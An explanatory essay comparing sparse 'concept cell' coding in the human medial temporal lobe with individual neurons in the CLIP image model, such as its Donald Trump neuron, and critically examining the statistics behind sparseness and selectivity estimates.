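A neuron that responds equally to all stimuli has an a_TR of 1. If a neuron fires at one fixed rate for some stimuli and is silent for the rest, a_TR equals the share of stimuli that make it fire. For the Aniston unit, with 4.85 spikes for each of seven pictures and 0.02 for each of the other 80, a_TR is 0.088, close to the share 7/87, or 0.080. Summing over neurons for one stimulus gives the population version.

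Many researchers use a rescaled form, (1 − a_TR)/(1 − 1/S), which, unlike a_TR, increases with sparseness, so 1 means extremely sparse. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* defines lifetime and population sparseness this way, and *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies the same formula to simulated neurons of a motion-sensitive visual area. One could also apply it to CLIP after setting negative activations to zero, as the network itself does.

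Background activity can swamp the graded measure, as Magyar and Collins (2014) demonstrate mathematically in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*. Suppose a cell fires about once per second for ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and 20 times per second for one picture in a thousand. Its a_TR is 0.31, compared with 0.34 without the special picture, so the response that makes the cell interesting barely changes the measure.

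In *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, Rolls and Tovee (1995) tested neurons in the temporal cortex of macaques on 23 faces and 45 other images and found an average sparseness of about 33%. Estimates for the human MTL are around 1% or below. Some of this gap may be real, since the monkey neurons were in a visual area, but some may arise because the monkey study used a graded measure and the human estimates used a threshold.

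Averages of the graded measure can also mislead, because they can combine two groups of neurons and describe neither accurately. *Selectivity of pyramidal cells and interneurons in the human medial temporal lobe* (Ison, Mormann and colleagues, 2011) reported values for single neurons that, according to Magyar and Collins, clustered below 0.1 and near 1. The high values came from probable interneurons, which mostly regulate neighbouring cells and often fire at a high rate regardless of the picture shown.

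### What a hit among ninety pictures implies

If a neuron responds to a share a of all the subjects a person knows, and an experimenter picks S of these subjects independently, the neuron will respond to at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − a)^S

The 2005 screening sessions used an average of 94 pictures (S = 94). If a cell responds to 0.5% of subjects (a = 0.5%), the probability P that at least one of those pictures shows a subject it responds to is about 38%. For a grandmother cell that responds to one subject out of 10,000, P is only 0.9%. A cell that responds to a picture in a set of this size is therefore much more likely to have many preferred subjects than just one, unless cells with many preferred subjects are very rare.

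*Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing* (Mormann, Kornblith and colleagues, 2008) reports recordings from 1,194 units in the hippocampus while patients looked at an average of 97 pictures of different subjects. Of these units, 175 responded to at least one picture. If every unit had been a grandmother cell for one of 10,000 subjects, only about 12 would have responded.

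This calculation treats the pictures as a random sample of what the patients knew, but the researchers chose celebrities, landmarks and relatives because cells tend to respond to them. If the brain devotes more cells to familiar subjects, even true grandmother cells would respond more often than the formula predicts. This could explain the hippocampal data only if the researchers were about 15 times as likely to find a matching cell for these pictures as for randomly chosen subjects.

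In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate of a. They used Bayes' rule, which shows how data should change the probabilities one assigns to different values of an unknown quantity. At the start they treated all values of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After a neuron has responded to k of S pictures, the probability density of a is

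f(a | k) = (S + 1) × C(S, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(S − k)

where C(S, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of S. A single silent neuron says little. If it has responded to none of 100 pictures, the average of this distribution is still about 1%. Waydo and colleagues therefore extended the method to whole sessions, using the number of pictures that drew a response from at least one unit and the number of units that responded to at least one picture.

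The estimates of a come from 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions with 11 patients. With a response threshold of five standard deviations above the baseline, the average estimate was 0.54% and the most likely value was 0.23%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, they were 1.2% and 0.70%, so the estimate depends considerably on what counts as a response.

Waydo and colleagues also worked out what 0.54% would mean for the MTL as a whole. If the MTL has about a billion neurons, a typical picture would activate around 5 million of them. If an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. Neither the number of neurons nor the number of objects comes from the recordings.

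The estimate could be too low if many of the units had nothing to do with representing objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive units, the estimate rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. But they think it is more likely to be too high, so they regard it as an upper bound. A group of electrode wires in the hippocampus may have 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers usually identify only one to five units per electrode. Most of the missing neurons are silent, and counting them would lower the estimate, as would using less familiar pictures.

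They also mention another interpretation, that the cells signal that something is familiar or recent instead of identifying it. The relevant set might then be the few hundred things the patient's memory is currently tracking, and each cell might respond to only one or a few of them. The estimated share would still be below 1%, but it would no longer imply that a cell has dozens of preferred subjects.

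### A small active group and a nearly silent majority

Waydo and colleagues assumed that all units have the same sparseness. For an average session, with 42 units and 88 pictures, their model predicted that 15.9 units would respond to a total of 17.9 pictures. In the recordings, an average of 7.9 units responded to a total of 16.4 pictures. They consider this good agreement, given how much the sessions varied. But half as many units as predicted responded to nearly as many pictures, which suggests that, contrary to their assumption, some units responded much more readily than others.

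Magyar and Collins tested this with the data from Mormann and colleagues. They assumed two groups of neurons, one with sparseness a_1 that makes up a share f of the total, and another with a much lower sparseness a_2. The probability that a randomly chosen unit responds to exactly k of S pictures is then

P(k) = C(S, k) × [f × a_1^k × (1 − a_1)^(S − k) + (1 − f) × a_2^k × (1 − a_2)^(S − k)]

The fitted values of f, a_1 and a_2 are those that make the observed counts most probable. For the hippocampus, the smaller group has a sparseness of 2.6% and the larger one about 0.1%. The smaller group contains 7% of the units according to the abstract and 6% according to the table of results. The expected numbers below are calculated from the published values, with 6% for the smaller group.

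| Pictures that a unit responded to | Units observed | Expected if all units are equally sparse | Expected with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 113 | 236 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 18 |

A model with a single sparseness cannot produce so many silent units along with 15 that responded to at least four pictures. Magyar and Collins also tried a model in which the larger group never responds. It fitted much better than the first but predicted too few units with exactly one response, so the larger group has to respond occasionally.

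The two-group model also fitted the entorhinal cortex well. It fitted the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex poorly, where Magyar and Collins think a different model is needed. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, had already derived two groups from the summary figures of the 2005 experiment. Those figures were just enough to determine the model's three parameters, so the later data were needed to test it.

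According to the model, about 99 of the 113 hippocampal units with exactly one response belong to the nearly silent group. On average, a unit in this group responds to one picture every ten sessions, so researchers see these units only because the group is so large. A unit that responds to several subjects in one session probably belongs to the other, smaller group and is not typical of the hippocampus.

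The same selection affects other published figures. Rey and colleagues report that units respond to 1–3% of the pictures on average. This presumably covers only responsive units, each of which must respond to at least 1% of the pictures if about 100 are shown. The 175 responsive hippocampal units in the table responded to 1.7 pictures on average, or 1.8%. The average over all 1,194 units is 0.26%.

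Multi-units make single neurons look less selective than they are, because a multi-unit responds whenever any of its neurons does. Magyar and Collins repeated the analysis, assuming for simplicity that 34% of the units were single neurons and the rest were pairs. The share of hippocampal neurons in the more active group fell to 4%, and the sparseness of the others fell to 0.06%.

The two groups are not necessarily two types of cell. Magyar and Collins note that several groups with similar sparseness would produce nearly the same counts as one, so the data show only that a few neurons respond to a few per cent of pictures and the vast majority respond far less often. They also suggest that a cell's group might depend on the subject matter. If the stimuli were musical tunes instead of famous people, some of the silent cells might become active and some of the active ones silent.

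Even the nearly silent cells do not come out as grandmother cells. A cell that responds to 0.1% of 10,000 to 30,000 objects has between 10 and 30 preferred objects. Magyar and Collins think people store many more concepts than that, especially if one counts memories of single events, but they also point out that a picture may activate several concepts at once. They give the relation as

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total number of concepts

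With a million stored concepts and a sparseness of 0.06%, the number of concepts a picture activates multiplied by the number each cell takes part in must equal 600. If a picture of Jennifer Aniston brings 20 related concepts and memories to mind, each cell would take part in 30. If the picture activates only the concept of her, each cell would take part in 600. Counts of responses cannot distinguish these cases. A cell that fires at her picture may stand for her, or for an episode of *Friends* that the picture calls to mind.

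### The case against grandmother cells and the localist reply

In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and others reject the idea that these neurons are grandmother cells. One of their arguments is that if only one cell in the whole brain responded to Jennifer Aniston, a few dozen wires would have a negligible chance of picking it up. They did find such a cell, so there must be many.

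As Quian Quiroga grants, this refutes only the most extreme version of the idea, which neither Konorski nor Lettvin held. In a milder version, many cells respond to each subject, but each cell responds to only one. Quian Quiroga considers this practically impossible to prove with so few pictures, and some cells do respond to several related people. One could count such a group, for example the Jedi of *Star Wars*, as a single broader subject, but he thinks the dispute is then only about wording.

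The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defends a localist view. Roy quotes his definition, in which each neuron stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing others. Bowers told Discover he found it striking that researchers could locate a neuron that responds to only one face out of a hundred. He argued that if large networks of neurons represented faces, each neuron should respond to most or all of the faces.

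That argument works against dense codes, in which a large share of the neurons helps represent each thing, but not against sparse ones. A neuron with a sparseness of 0.5% would respond to none of a hundred faces about 61% of the time and to exactly one about 30% of the time, even if it had 50 preferred subjects in all. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, make the related objection that Bowers takes too narrow a view of distributed representations.

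Bowers has a better reply to the finding that cells respond to more than one person. He argues that a cell dedicated to one person may also respond weakly to related inputs, as long as only that person makes it fire strongly enough for a clear identification. This predicts that a cell should fire much more strongly for one person than for the others. The Oprah Winfrey neuron fits the prediction, since it responds more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. Most other cells that respond to several people do not seem to fit it, since Rey, Gori and colleagues found that the strength of a cell's response usually differs little from one person to the next.

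Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, defends localism on different grounds. He calls a neuron localist if its activity can be interpreted without knowing what other neurons are doing, and he argues that only dense codes should count as distributed. Concept cells are localist under these definitions, which no longer require a cell to represent only one concept. Roy also reports an objection by James McClelland, who asked whether the brain has a dedicated representation for the particular type of chicken he had bought the previous evening. People can remember any number of such temporary categories, and it is hard to see how each could have its own cells in advance.

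In his earlier article, Roy cites an estimate by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that 40% of MTL cells have such explicit responses. This is probably the share of responsive cells, not of all cells. In the 2005 experiment, 51 units were invariant, which is 39% of the 132 responsive units but 5% of the 993 recorded.

Barwich objects that defences of grandmother cells rest on such cells being possible, which she considers too weak a standard. The estimates of sparseness favour the view that each cell responds to several concepts and each concept activates many cells, but they don't settle the matter because they depend on a guess at how many concepts there are. If the MTL tracked only a few hundred concepts at a time, as Waydo and colleagues thought possible, the same recordings would be compatible with each cell responding to a single concept, at least for a while.

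### The 650 images that tested the Trump neuron

The most careful test of selectivity in CLIP was done on the Donald Trump neuron. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand into categories. The labeller did not see the activations. The researchers then estimated the share of images in each category at each level of activation. At activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of images were related to Trump.

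This share is the neuron's precision, the probability that an image is about Trump given that the neuron is highly active. It says nothing about recall, the probability that the neuron is highly active given that the image is about Trump. The two are linked by

P(high | Trump) = P(Trump | high) × P(high) / P(Trump)

and the labelling study supplies only the first term on the right. Suppose, with invented figures, that one image in 2,000 is about Trump and one in 10,000 activates the neuron above 30 standard deviations. With a precision of 90%, the recall would be 18%, so the neuron would stay below that level for four out of five images about him. The researchers' test with photographs of people at microphones does not fill this gap, because it did not cover the drawings, hats and slogans that also counted as related to him.

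In the human experiments, Quian Quiroga and colleagues could see when a unit missed a picture of its subject, but they could test for false alarms on only about 80 other pictures. A unit that responds to none of 80 randomly chosen pictures could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%, at the 95% confidence level. In the invented example above, the Trump neuron would exceed 30 standard deviations for only one unrelated image in 100,000. The evidence that false alarms are rare is therefore stronger for the CLIP neuron than for any human cell, because no patient could look at so many pictures.

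The 90% precision is for images related to Trump, which is a broader category than images of Trump himself. If a human cell had fired at a picture of a red campaign hat alone, the 2005 analysis would have counted this as a response to a picture that didn't show the person, and the cell's score would have dropped.

Some CLIP neurons are harder to describe. Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several seemingly unrelated things, each of which made sense on its own. The researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

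### Why thirty standard deviations is not six times five

Quian Quiroga and colleagues required a response of more than five standard deviations above the baseline, while Goh and colleagues report activations above 30. The two standard deviations measure different things, so the higher figure is not evidence that the CLIP neuron responds more strongly or more selectively.

Goh and colleagues describe the tails of CLIP's activation distributions as exponential, which means that beyond a certain point, each equal increase in activation reduces the number of images that reach that level by the same factor. In a normal distribution, the factor grows with every increase, so extreme values become rare much faster, and values 30 standard deviations from the average practically never occur.

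A neuron that is usually silent has a small standard deviation, so its rare responses are very large when measured in standard deviations. If a neuron has the activation v for a small share p of images and zero for all others, its standard deviation is about v × √p, and each response is about 1/√p standard deviations from zero. For a neuron that responds to one image in 900, this comes to 30. More generally, Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, implies that at most about one image in 900 can lie above 30 standard deviations if the average activation is close to zero. At that threshold, the Trump neuron's lifetime sparseness over the dataset is about 0.1% or less. This limit follows from the choice of threshold, and at ten standard deviations it would be about 1%, so its similarity to the figure for the nearly silent cells of the hippocampus means little.

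The human criterion uses the variation in a cell's firing before any picture appears, not its variation from picture to picture. The Aniston unit averaged 0.02 spikes in the period before a picture. If these spikes came at random, their standard deviation was about 0.14, and the response of 4.85 spikes was about 34 standard deviations above the baseline. The same response is only about 3.7 standard deviations from zero when measured against the variation over all 87 pictures, which is how Goh and colleagues measure CLIP. This second figure is low mainly because the researchers showed many pictures of Aniston in the session. A ratio between a cell's figure and a CLIP neuron's is meaningful only if both are calculated with the same formula from the same set of pictures.

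The exponential tail points to a difference between the Trump neuron and human concept cells. Many human cells respond in a nearly binary way, whereas the Trump neuron's activation varies continuously with how closely an image is associated with him. Rolls and his co-workers found that a face cell in the monkey's visual cortex also gives graded responses, firing strongly for some faces and progressively less for others, with a roughly exponential distribution. In this respect the CLIP neuron resembles the visual neurons that send input to the MTL more than it resembles the concept cells.

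CLIP's Donald Trump neuron fits part of Bowers's account of a grandmother cell better than most human concept cells do, because it responds most strongly to one person and more weakly to his associates. But Bowers's definition also requires that the cell not contribute directly to the representation of anyone else. According to Goh and colleagues, the neuron's weaker response to Mike Pence helps CLIP represent Pence, so it does not meet this requirement.

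Weaker activations also affect CLIP's matching score, which has no threshold at 30 standard deviations. Suppose a neuron's activations follow an exponential distribution across the images that activate it. The images that activate it to more than three times the average would then make up 5% of those images and account for 20% of the summed activation. A study of only the strongest responses can therefore correctly identify what activates the neuron most but miss most of what the neuron contributes to the score.

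### Thousands of neurons against millions of cells

The last convolutional layer of RN50x4 has about 2,560 neurons, which must represent everything CLIP can recognize at that stage. If each neuron stood for only one thing, the layer could represent only about 2,560 things. Roy points out that n neurons that are each either on or off can represent n concepts in a localist code, but can form 2^n patterns in a distributed one. Even with only ten of the 2,560 neurons active at a time, there are about 3 × 10^27 possible patterns.

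CLIP cannot use nearly that many combinations, because patterns that share many neurons are easy to confuse, and the matching score is only a sum of the channels, weighted by the caption. But combinations explain how the model can recognize far more people than it has person neurons. A politician without his own neuron might be represented by moderate activity in neurons for a country, a party colleague, an age group and a style of dress. A caption with his name would then give weight to all of these neurons.

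The MTL has much less need than CLIP to use its cells efficiently. With a billion cells and a sparseness of 0.54%, two unrelated concepts would each activate about 5.4 million cells and share about 29,000 by chance. This overlap is only half a per cent of either group, so the groups are easy to tell apart even though a single cell can respond to more than one concept. Losing a few thousand cells would also make little difference. At the same sparseness, an image would activate only about 14 neurons in CLIP's layer, and losing one would remove a noticeable part of the pattern.

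That figure of 14 is hypothetical. Goh and colleagues do not report the layer's lifetime or population sparseness, and no one else appears to have published either measurement. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that translate CLIP's activations into a larger set of rarely active units. The training forces those units to be sparse, so their sparseness is not that of the original neurons. It would not be difficult to measure the original neurons by running a large, varied set of images through the model, setting negative activations to zero, and computing a_TR for each neuron and for each image. For a fair comparison with the MTL, the set should include the pictures that patients saw, with one picture of each subject.

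The apparent spread of the human code also depends on what researchers try to decode from it. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reports that hippocampal neurons encode five categories of pictures in a distributed way. The analysis covered 721 neurons from 24 people and counted a neuron as uninvolved only if a statistical model gave it zero weight in predicting the category. A neuron can contribute to such a prediction without passing the threshold for a response to any single picture, so this result does not contradict the estimates of Waydo and colleagues or of Magyar and Collins.

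Electrodes reach so few brain cells that finding one that responds to Halle Berry implies that a great many others do too. In CLIP, researchers can inspect all 2,560 neurons of the layer, so finding one for Spider-Man implies nothing about how many others there are.

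## Concepts, associations or shared looks: what the responses track

A cell may respond to several subjects because they have something in common, or the grouping may be random. Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow starred in the same television series, so a cell that fires for both could reflect what the patient knows or remembers about *Friends*. They are also blonde women of similar age, so the cell could instead respond to a type of face. CLIP's neurons are ambiguous in the same way, and because CLIP can read text, a neuron could also respond to two things because their names are spelled alike.

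### Associated people and places

De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, tested whether the people and places that a unit responds to are more closely associated than others. They used recordings from 99 screening sessions in which 49 patients saw pictures of people and places. They kept the response threshold of five standard deviations used in 2005. Of 550 responsive units, 261 responded to more than one picture, and these responded to three on average.

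The researchers measured association in two ways. After 24 of the sessions, 12 patients rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they related the subjects of 10 to 15 pictures to one another. The set included the pictures that had drawn responses. For all 99 sessions, the researchers also computed a score from web searches:

a_ij = log₂ [ hits(i and j) / (hits(i) × hits(j)) ]

hits(i) is the number of web pages that mention subject i, and hits(i and j) is the number that mention both subjects. The division corrects for fame, since two very famous people appear on many of the same pages even if they have nothing to do with each other. The web score cannot cover a patient's relatives, but for famous subjects it agreed with the personal ratings better than chance in 11 of the 12 patients.

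For each unit, the researchers then compared the average association between pairs of subjects that both drew a response with the average for pairs in which only one did. A neuron in one patient's hippocampus, for example, fired for three of the patient's relatives and for two celebrities whom the patient related to one of those relatives. The average was 0.89 for pairs that both drew a response and 0.12 for pairs in which only one did, in standard deviations of the patient's ratings.

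Across the population, stimuli that activated the same unit were more closely associated than other pairs. The difference was significant among the 19 single units with personal ratings. With the web score, it appeared in both the 129 single units and the 132 multi-units, and for the single units the probability of such a result by chance was below one in ten million. The single units also showed the effect both within categories, as with two actors, and across them, as with an actor and a place.

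However, a unit that responds to one picture usually does not respond to others associated with it. The probability that it did was about 4% for a strongly associated picture and about 1% for a weakly associated one. When De Falco and colleagues tested each unit separately, the pattern of responses correlated significantly with the web scores in only 19% of 399 units, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

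To test whether shared looks, rather than association, explained the responses, the researchers compared the pictures themselves. They shrank each one to 160 by 160 grey pixels and correlated the pixels, then repeated the analysis with two measures that are less sensitive to alignment. For single units, association was better than any of these measures at distinguishing the pairs that drew responses. This rules out similar pictures as the explanation, but not similar faces. Pixels also depend on pose and background, so pixel similarity can be a poor measure of whether two faces look alike. Pairs that cross categories, such as an actor and a place, are better evidence against shared looks because the two don't resemble each other.

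Alternatively, a cell might have represented only one subject and fired for the others because they reminded the patient of it. De Falco and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because the responses to associated subjects took 253 milliseconds, whereas cells in an earlier experiment took 409 milliseconds on average to respond when a cue made patients imagine a picture.

### What single cells can show

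Supporters of the view that associations explain the responses often cite striking examples. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) stress that the cell that fired for Aniston and Kudrow did not fire for the other *Friends* actors. They conclude that it represented an association from the patient's own experience rather than the category "*Friends* cast".

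The general rate of 4% makes the lack of response to the other actors weaker evidence. Suppose the patient associated all five of Aniston's co-stars with her equally strongly. A cell that fires for Aniston would then have about an 82% chance of firing for none of them, about a 17% chance of firing for exactly one, and almost no chance of firing for all five. A cell that responds to one co-star and not the other four is therefore to be expected even if the patient knew them only as the cast of a series.

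Another cell fired for photographs of Mr. T, his written name and Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone. All three acted in the *Rocky* films. Looks are a poor explanation, since Mr. T is a Black American with a mohawk and Lundgren is a tall blond Swede. Arruda and Quian Quiroga again infer an association from experience rather than a category. But Mr. T and Lundgren both played Rocky's opponents, and Stallone played Rocky, so the category "Rocky's opponents" would fit all three observations.

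Their third cell, in the hippocampus, responded to pictures of the inside and outside of an airplane and of the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*. No shared feature of the pictures could explain this. Arruda and Quian Quiroga acknowledge that the cell might reflect either the knowledge that Nielsen was in the film or a memory of watching it.

Other examples are consistent with every explanation. De Falco and colleagues describe a neuron that fired for Superman and Mr. Incredible but not for Homer Simpson. The two heroes are associated, belong to the same category and look alike. Both are broad-chested men in tight costumes with an emblem on the front.

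### A map of faces

In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025), Cao, Wang and colleagues argued that looks account for many of the responses. Their co-authors included De Falco and Hernan Rey, who had both studied associations with Quian Quiroga. In the main experiment, 12 patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each, and pressed a button whenever a photograph appeared twice in a row. The researchers recorded 2,082 neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus and analysed the 1,577 that fired more than 0.15 times per second.

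A neuron counted as an identity neuron if its firing differed significantly between the 50 people (at the 5% level) and its average firing for at least one person was two standard deviations above its average for all 50. Of the 155 neurons that met both conditions, 53 responded to one person and 102 to several, usually two or three.

To test whether those people looked alike without relying on who they were, Cao and colleagues used VGG-Face, an artificial network trained to recognize faces. It had learned only from photographs, with no information about films, marriages or careers. For each photograph, the researchers recorded the activity of thousands of units in one of the network's layers.

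The t-SNE algorithm then reduced each of these long lists of numbers to two coordinates, making each photograph a point on a flat map. It places photographs close together if the network represents them similarly. On maps made from the later layers, each person's ten photographs formed a cluster, and people with similar features lay near one another. One axis of such a map roughly separated men from women, and darker-skinned faces gathered in one corner.

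The next step was to add a neuron's responses to the map. At the position of each photograph, the researchers entered the neuron's firing rate, then smoothed the result so that each response spread to its surroundings. If photograph i lies at position z_i and drew the firing rate r_i, the smoothed value at any position z has the form

D(z) = Σ_i r_i × exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far a response spreads. High values mark parts of the map where the photographs tended to make the neuron fire.

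Since peaks can also arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the responses among the photographs 1,000 times and computed a new map each time. They kept only areas that were large enough and where the real map exceeded the shuffled ones at the 1% level. They counted a neuron as responding to shared features if all the people it responded to lay in one such area.

Of the 102 neurons that responded to several people, 42 passed. The 102 came from maps of four layers of the network, with between 25 and 30 neurons from each layer. For the 42 that passed, the areas covered between 2% and 10% of the map, and the faces inside them shared combinations of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. The other 60 neurons responded to people in separate parts of the map.

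### Setting looks against associations

People who look alike also tend to be conceptually related. Five patients rated all 1,225 pairs of celebrities twice, first for how conceptually related they were and later for how similar they looked. The two ratings correlated at 0.40 on average, and at 0.52 among 40 volunteers without electrodes. Cao and colleagues conclude that 48–60% of the variation in one rating is unexplained by the other. The correct figures are higher, which strengthens their case. The share of variation that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84% unexplained and one of 0.52 leaves 73%.

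The patients rated each pair while looking at the two faces side by side. They did not know all the celebrities, and they had little besides looks to judge the unfamiliar ones by. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the rating task, although it also appeared for faces that the patients knew.

For 62 neurons from these five patients, the researchers tested separately whether the people that a neuron responded to looked more alike, and were more closely related, than other pairs:

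| | More closely related | Not more closely related |
|---|---|---|
| **Looked more alike** | 21 neurons | 16 neurons |
| **Did not look more alike** | 6 neurons | 19 neurons |

These counts depend on a questionable test. If a neuron responds to two of the 50 people, those two form one pair, and 96 other pairs combine one of them with someone else. Cao and colleagues report a paired t-test, which is an odd choice for groups of such unequal size. If the test compared the average of the 96 pairs with the value of the one pair, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation would be enough to pass. Assuming normally distributed scores, chance alone would then put roughly two dozen of the 62 neurons in the top row and as many in the left-hand column. The top row actually has 37 and the left-hand column 27, so the excess is clear for looks and slight for relatedness.

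Cao and colleagues also applied the web score that had worked well in 2016. It did not distinguish pairs of people who activated the same neuron from other pairs, either among the neurons for shared features or among the rest. The result for the rest is surprising, because the earlier findings suggest that association should explain a neuron's responses to two people when looks do not. Perhaps the celebrities were too uniform, since they came from a standard collection of faces, whereas in 2016 the researchers chose some pictures to suit the patient's interests. Many of the neurons may also not have been reliably selective, in which case neither looks nor association would explain their responses.

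### Faces that nobody knows

The strongest evidence for shared looks comes from faces the patients didn't know. Ten of the patients also saw photographs of 144 strangers, including twins, parents with their children, and married couples. The researchers recorded 699 neurons in both experiments and placed both sets of faces on the same map. For 26 neurons, some of the strangers fell inside the area that the researchers had identified using the celebrities' faces. These neurons fired more for those strangers than for the ones outside the area.

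This counts as a prediction because the researchers fixed the area before they looked at the responses to the new faces. But the difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.008. A two-sided test would have given about 0.015.

In a further experiment, six patients judged how trustworthy or dominant 300 computer-generated faces looked. The faces showed no real people, and a program had built them by varying numerical settings for shape and skin texture. Cao and colleagues could therefore use those settings as the map's coordinates and didn't need VGG-Face. They found that 61 of 658 neurons, more than they expected by chance, fired more for faces in certain areas of the map.

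A neuron can respond to a certain kind of face without being an identity neuron, and such a neuron is not a concept cell even if it is next to one. Across the six later layers of VGG-Face, Cao and colleagues found 417 neurons with a preferred area in the celebrity experiment, but 312 of them did not meet the conditions for responding to particular people.

### The reply and what the data settle

Arruda and Quian Quiroga raise several objections, the first being that the patients saw each photograph only once. This is true, but there were ten photographs of each celebrity, so a neuron's average response to one person comes from ten presentations, compared with six per picture in the usual screening sessions. The objection matters more for the maps, where each photograph has its own position and contributes a single noisy response.

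They also consider the criterion weak, and describe it as two standard deviations above baseline. The criterion actually required a response two standard deviations above the neuron's average response to all the celebrities, as well as a pass on the test for differences between people. The criticism still holds, because if none of the 1,577 neurons had distinguished between people, about 79 would have passed that test at the 5% level by chance. The other condition removes few of these, since a neuron whose average responses to different people vary randomly in a normal distribution will exceed this threshold for about one person in 50. As many as half of the 155 identity neurons could therefore be false positives.

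False positives are a poor explanation for the neurons with a preferred type of face, though. If a neuron seems to respond to two people only by chance, those two people usually won't look alike. Some pairs will, which inflates the count of 42, but this cannot explain why the neurons also fired more for strangers with similar faces.

Another objection is that the responses came too late for visual analysis. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite a latency of 438 milliseconds, but that figure is for the neurons that responded to only one person. The neurons for shared features began to respond after 264 milliseconds, and those for related people after 387. Cao and colleagues interpret this order as a sign that the brain turns features into identities step by step. This evidence is also inconclusive, because De Falco and colleagues, who measured latency differently, found an average of 253 milliseconds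 for responses to associated subjects.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that relationships between the people, rather than their features, may have determined the responses. Cao and colleagues can't entirely rule this out for the celebrities, but it doesn't explain the responses to strangers or computer-generated faces, which the reply does not discuss. A stronger objection is that the maps show weak responses inside many of the preferred areas and strong ones outside, so looks explain only part of what makes these neurons fire.

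Cao and colleagues also responded to the criticism that their criterion was weak by reanalysing a public dataset from *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (Rey, De Falco and colleagues, 2018). The dataset contains well-characterized identity neurons and faces that the patients knew. They again found neurons that responded to people who looked alike, neurons that responded to related people, and neurons that did both.

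There is good evidence that some MTL cells respond to associated subjects that look nothing alike, and that some neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus prefer faces of a certain type. It is not known how many cells that respond strongly and reliably to a person also respond to that person's lookalikes. Researchers could find out by identifying a cell's preferred person with the strict criterion, then showing pictures of strangers who resemble that person and of the person's friends and colleagues who do not.

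### The Trump neuron, person by person

Goh and colleagues directly compared the responses of CLIP's Donald Trump neuron to photographs of 11 public figures at microphones. They removed pictures without a clear view of the face and took the neuron's median activation for each person.

Photographs of Trump activated the neuron most. Those of his vice-president, Mike Pence, and his adviser Steve Bannon activated it less strongly. The published chart appears to rank the 11 people by activation, and it places Hillary Clinton next, ahead of the Republican senator Ted Cruz. If so, the neuron's responses would fit how often people appear in the same news as Trump better than how much they agree with him politically, since Clinton was his opponent in the 2016 election.

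Looks could explain some of the ranking, since Pence and Bannon are older white men like Trump, while Nelson Mandela and Martin Luther King Jr. are at the bottom. But Barack Obama ranks above Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos, which politics explains more easily than resemblance does. The neuron also responds to campaign hats and to the words "The Wall", which have nothing to do with a face. Still, this test does not separate looks from associations, which Cao and colleagues tried to do. That would require photographs of unknown people who resemble Trump.

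### What a negative activation means

Photographs of King pushed the Trump neuron's activation well below zero. Goh and colleagues first noticed such values in the 650 images they had sorted by hand, where all four images about Black or gay rights had strongly negative activations. With only four examples, they then searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten images for each. Activations ranged from about −3 to −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of King were at −4 or lower, while a less specific image of Black teenagers with raised fists was at −2.5.

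Goh and colleagues suggest that the strongest negative activations come from things that are, in a very abstract sense, a neuron's opposite. This fits a neuron they associate with mental illness, which responds negatively to sport, music events and photographs with pets. It fits less well with the musician Eminem and the video game *Fortnite*, which also drive the Trump neuron strongly negative but aren't obvious opposites of Trump. A more modest interpretation is that the presence of either in an image is evidence against a caption about Trump. Training rewards CLIP for rejecting wrong captions, so such evidence is useful even if the subjects of the image and the caption aren't opposites.

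The network sets negative values to zero before it computes the matching score, so −5 has the same effect on the score as −1. The difference matters only if a picture also contains something that activates the neuron, such as a Trump campaign sign behind a civil rights march. The march could then cancel the effect of the sign, and the neuron's output would stay at zero.

Researchers would have trouble finding anything similar in concept cells. These cells fire so little at rest that their activity would look the same whether a picture suppressed them or had no effect.

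### *Friends*, *Star Wars* and Philadelphia

CLIP's *Friends* neuron fires for Jennifer Aniston, but Goh and colleagues named it after the series because it responds to the series more generally. The human cell that fired for Aniston and Kudrow was silent for the rest of the cast, so it did not represent the series as a whole. CLIP's *Star Wars* neuron is one of what the researchers call "fictional universe neurons", which respond to the characters and concepts of one fictional world. One human unit is known to respond to two *Star Wars* characters, Luke Skywalker and Yoda. In both comparisons, the CLIP neuron covers a topic, whereas the human cell seems to cover a few things within it.

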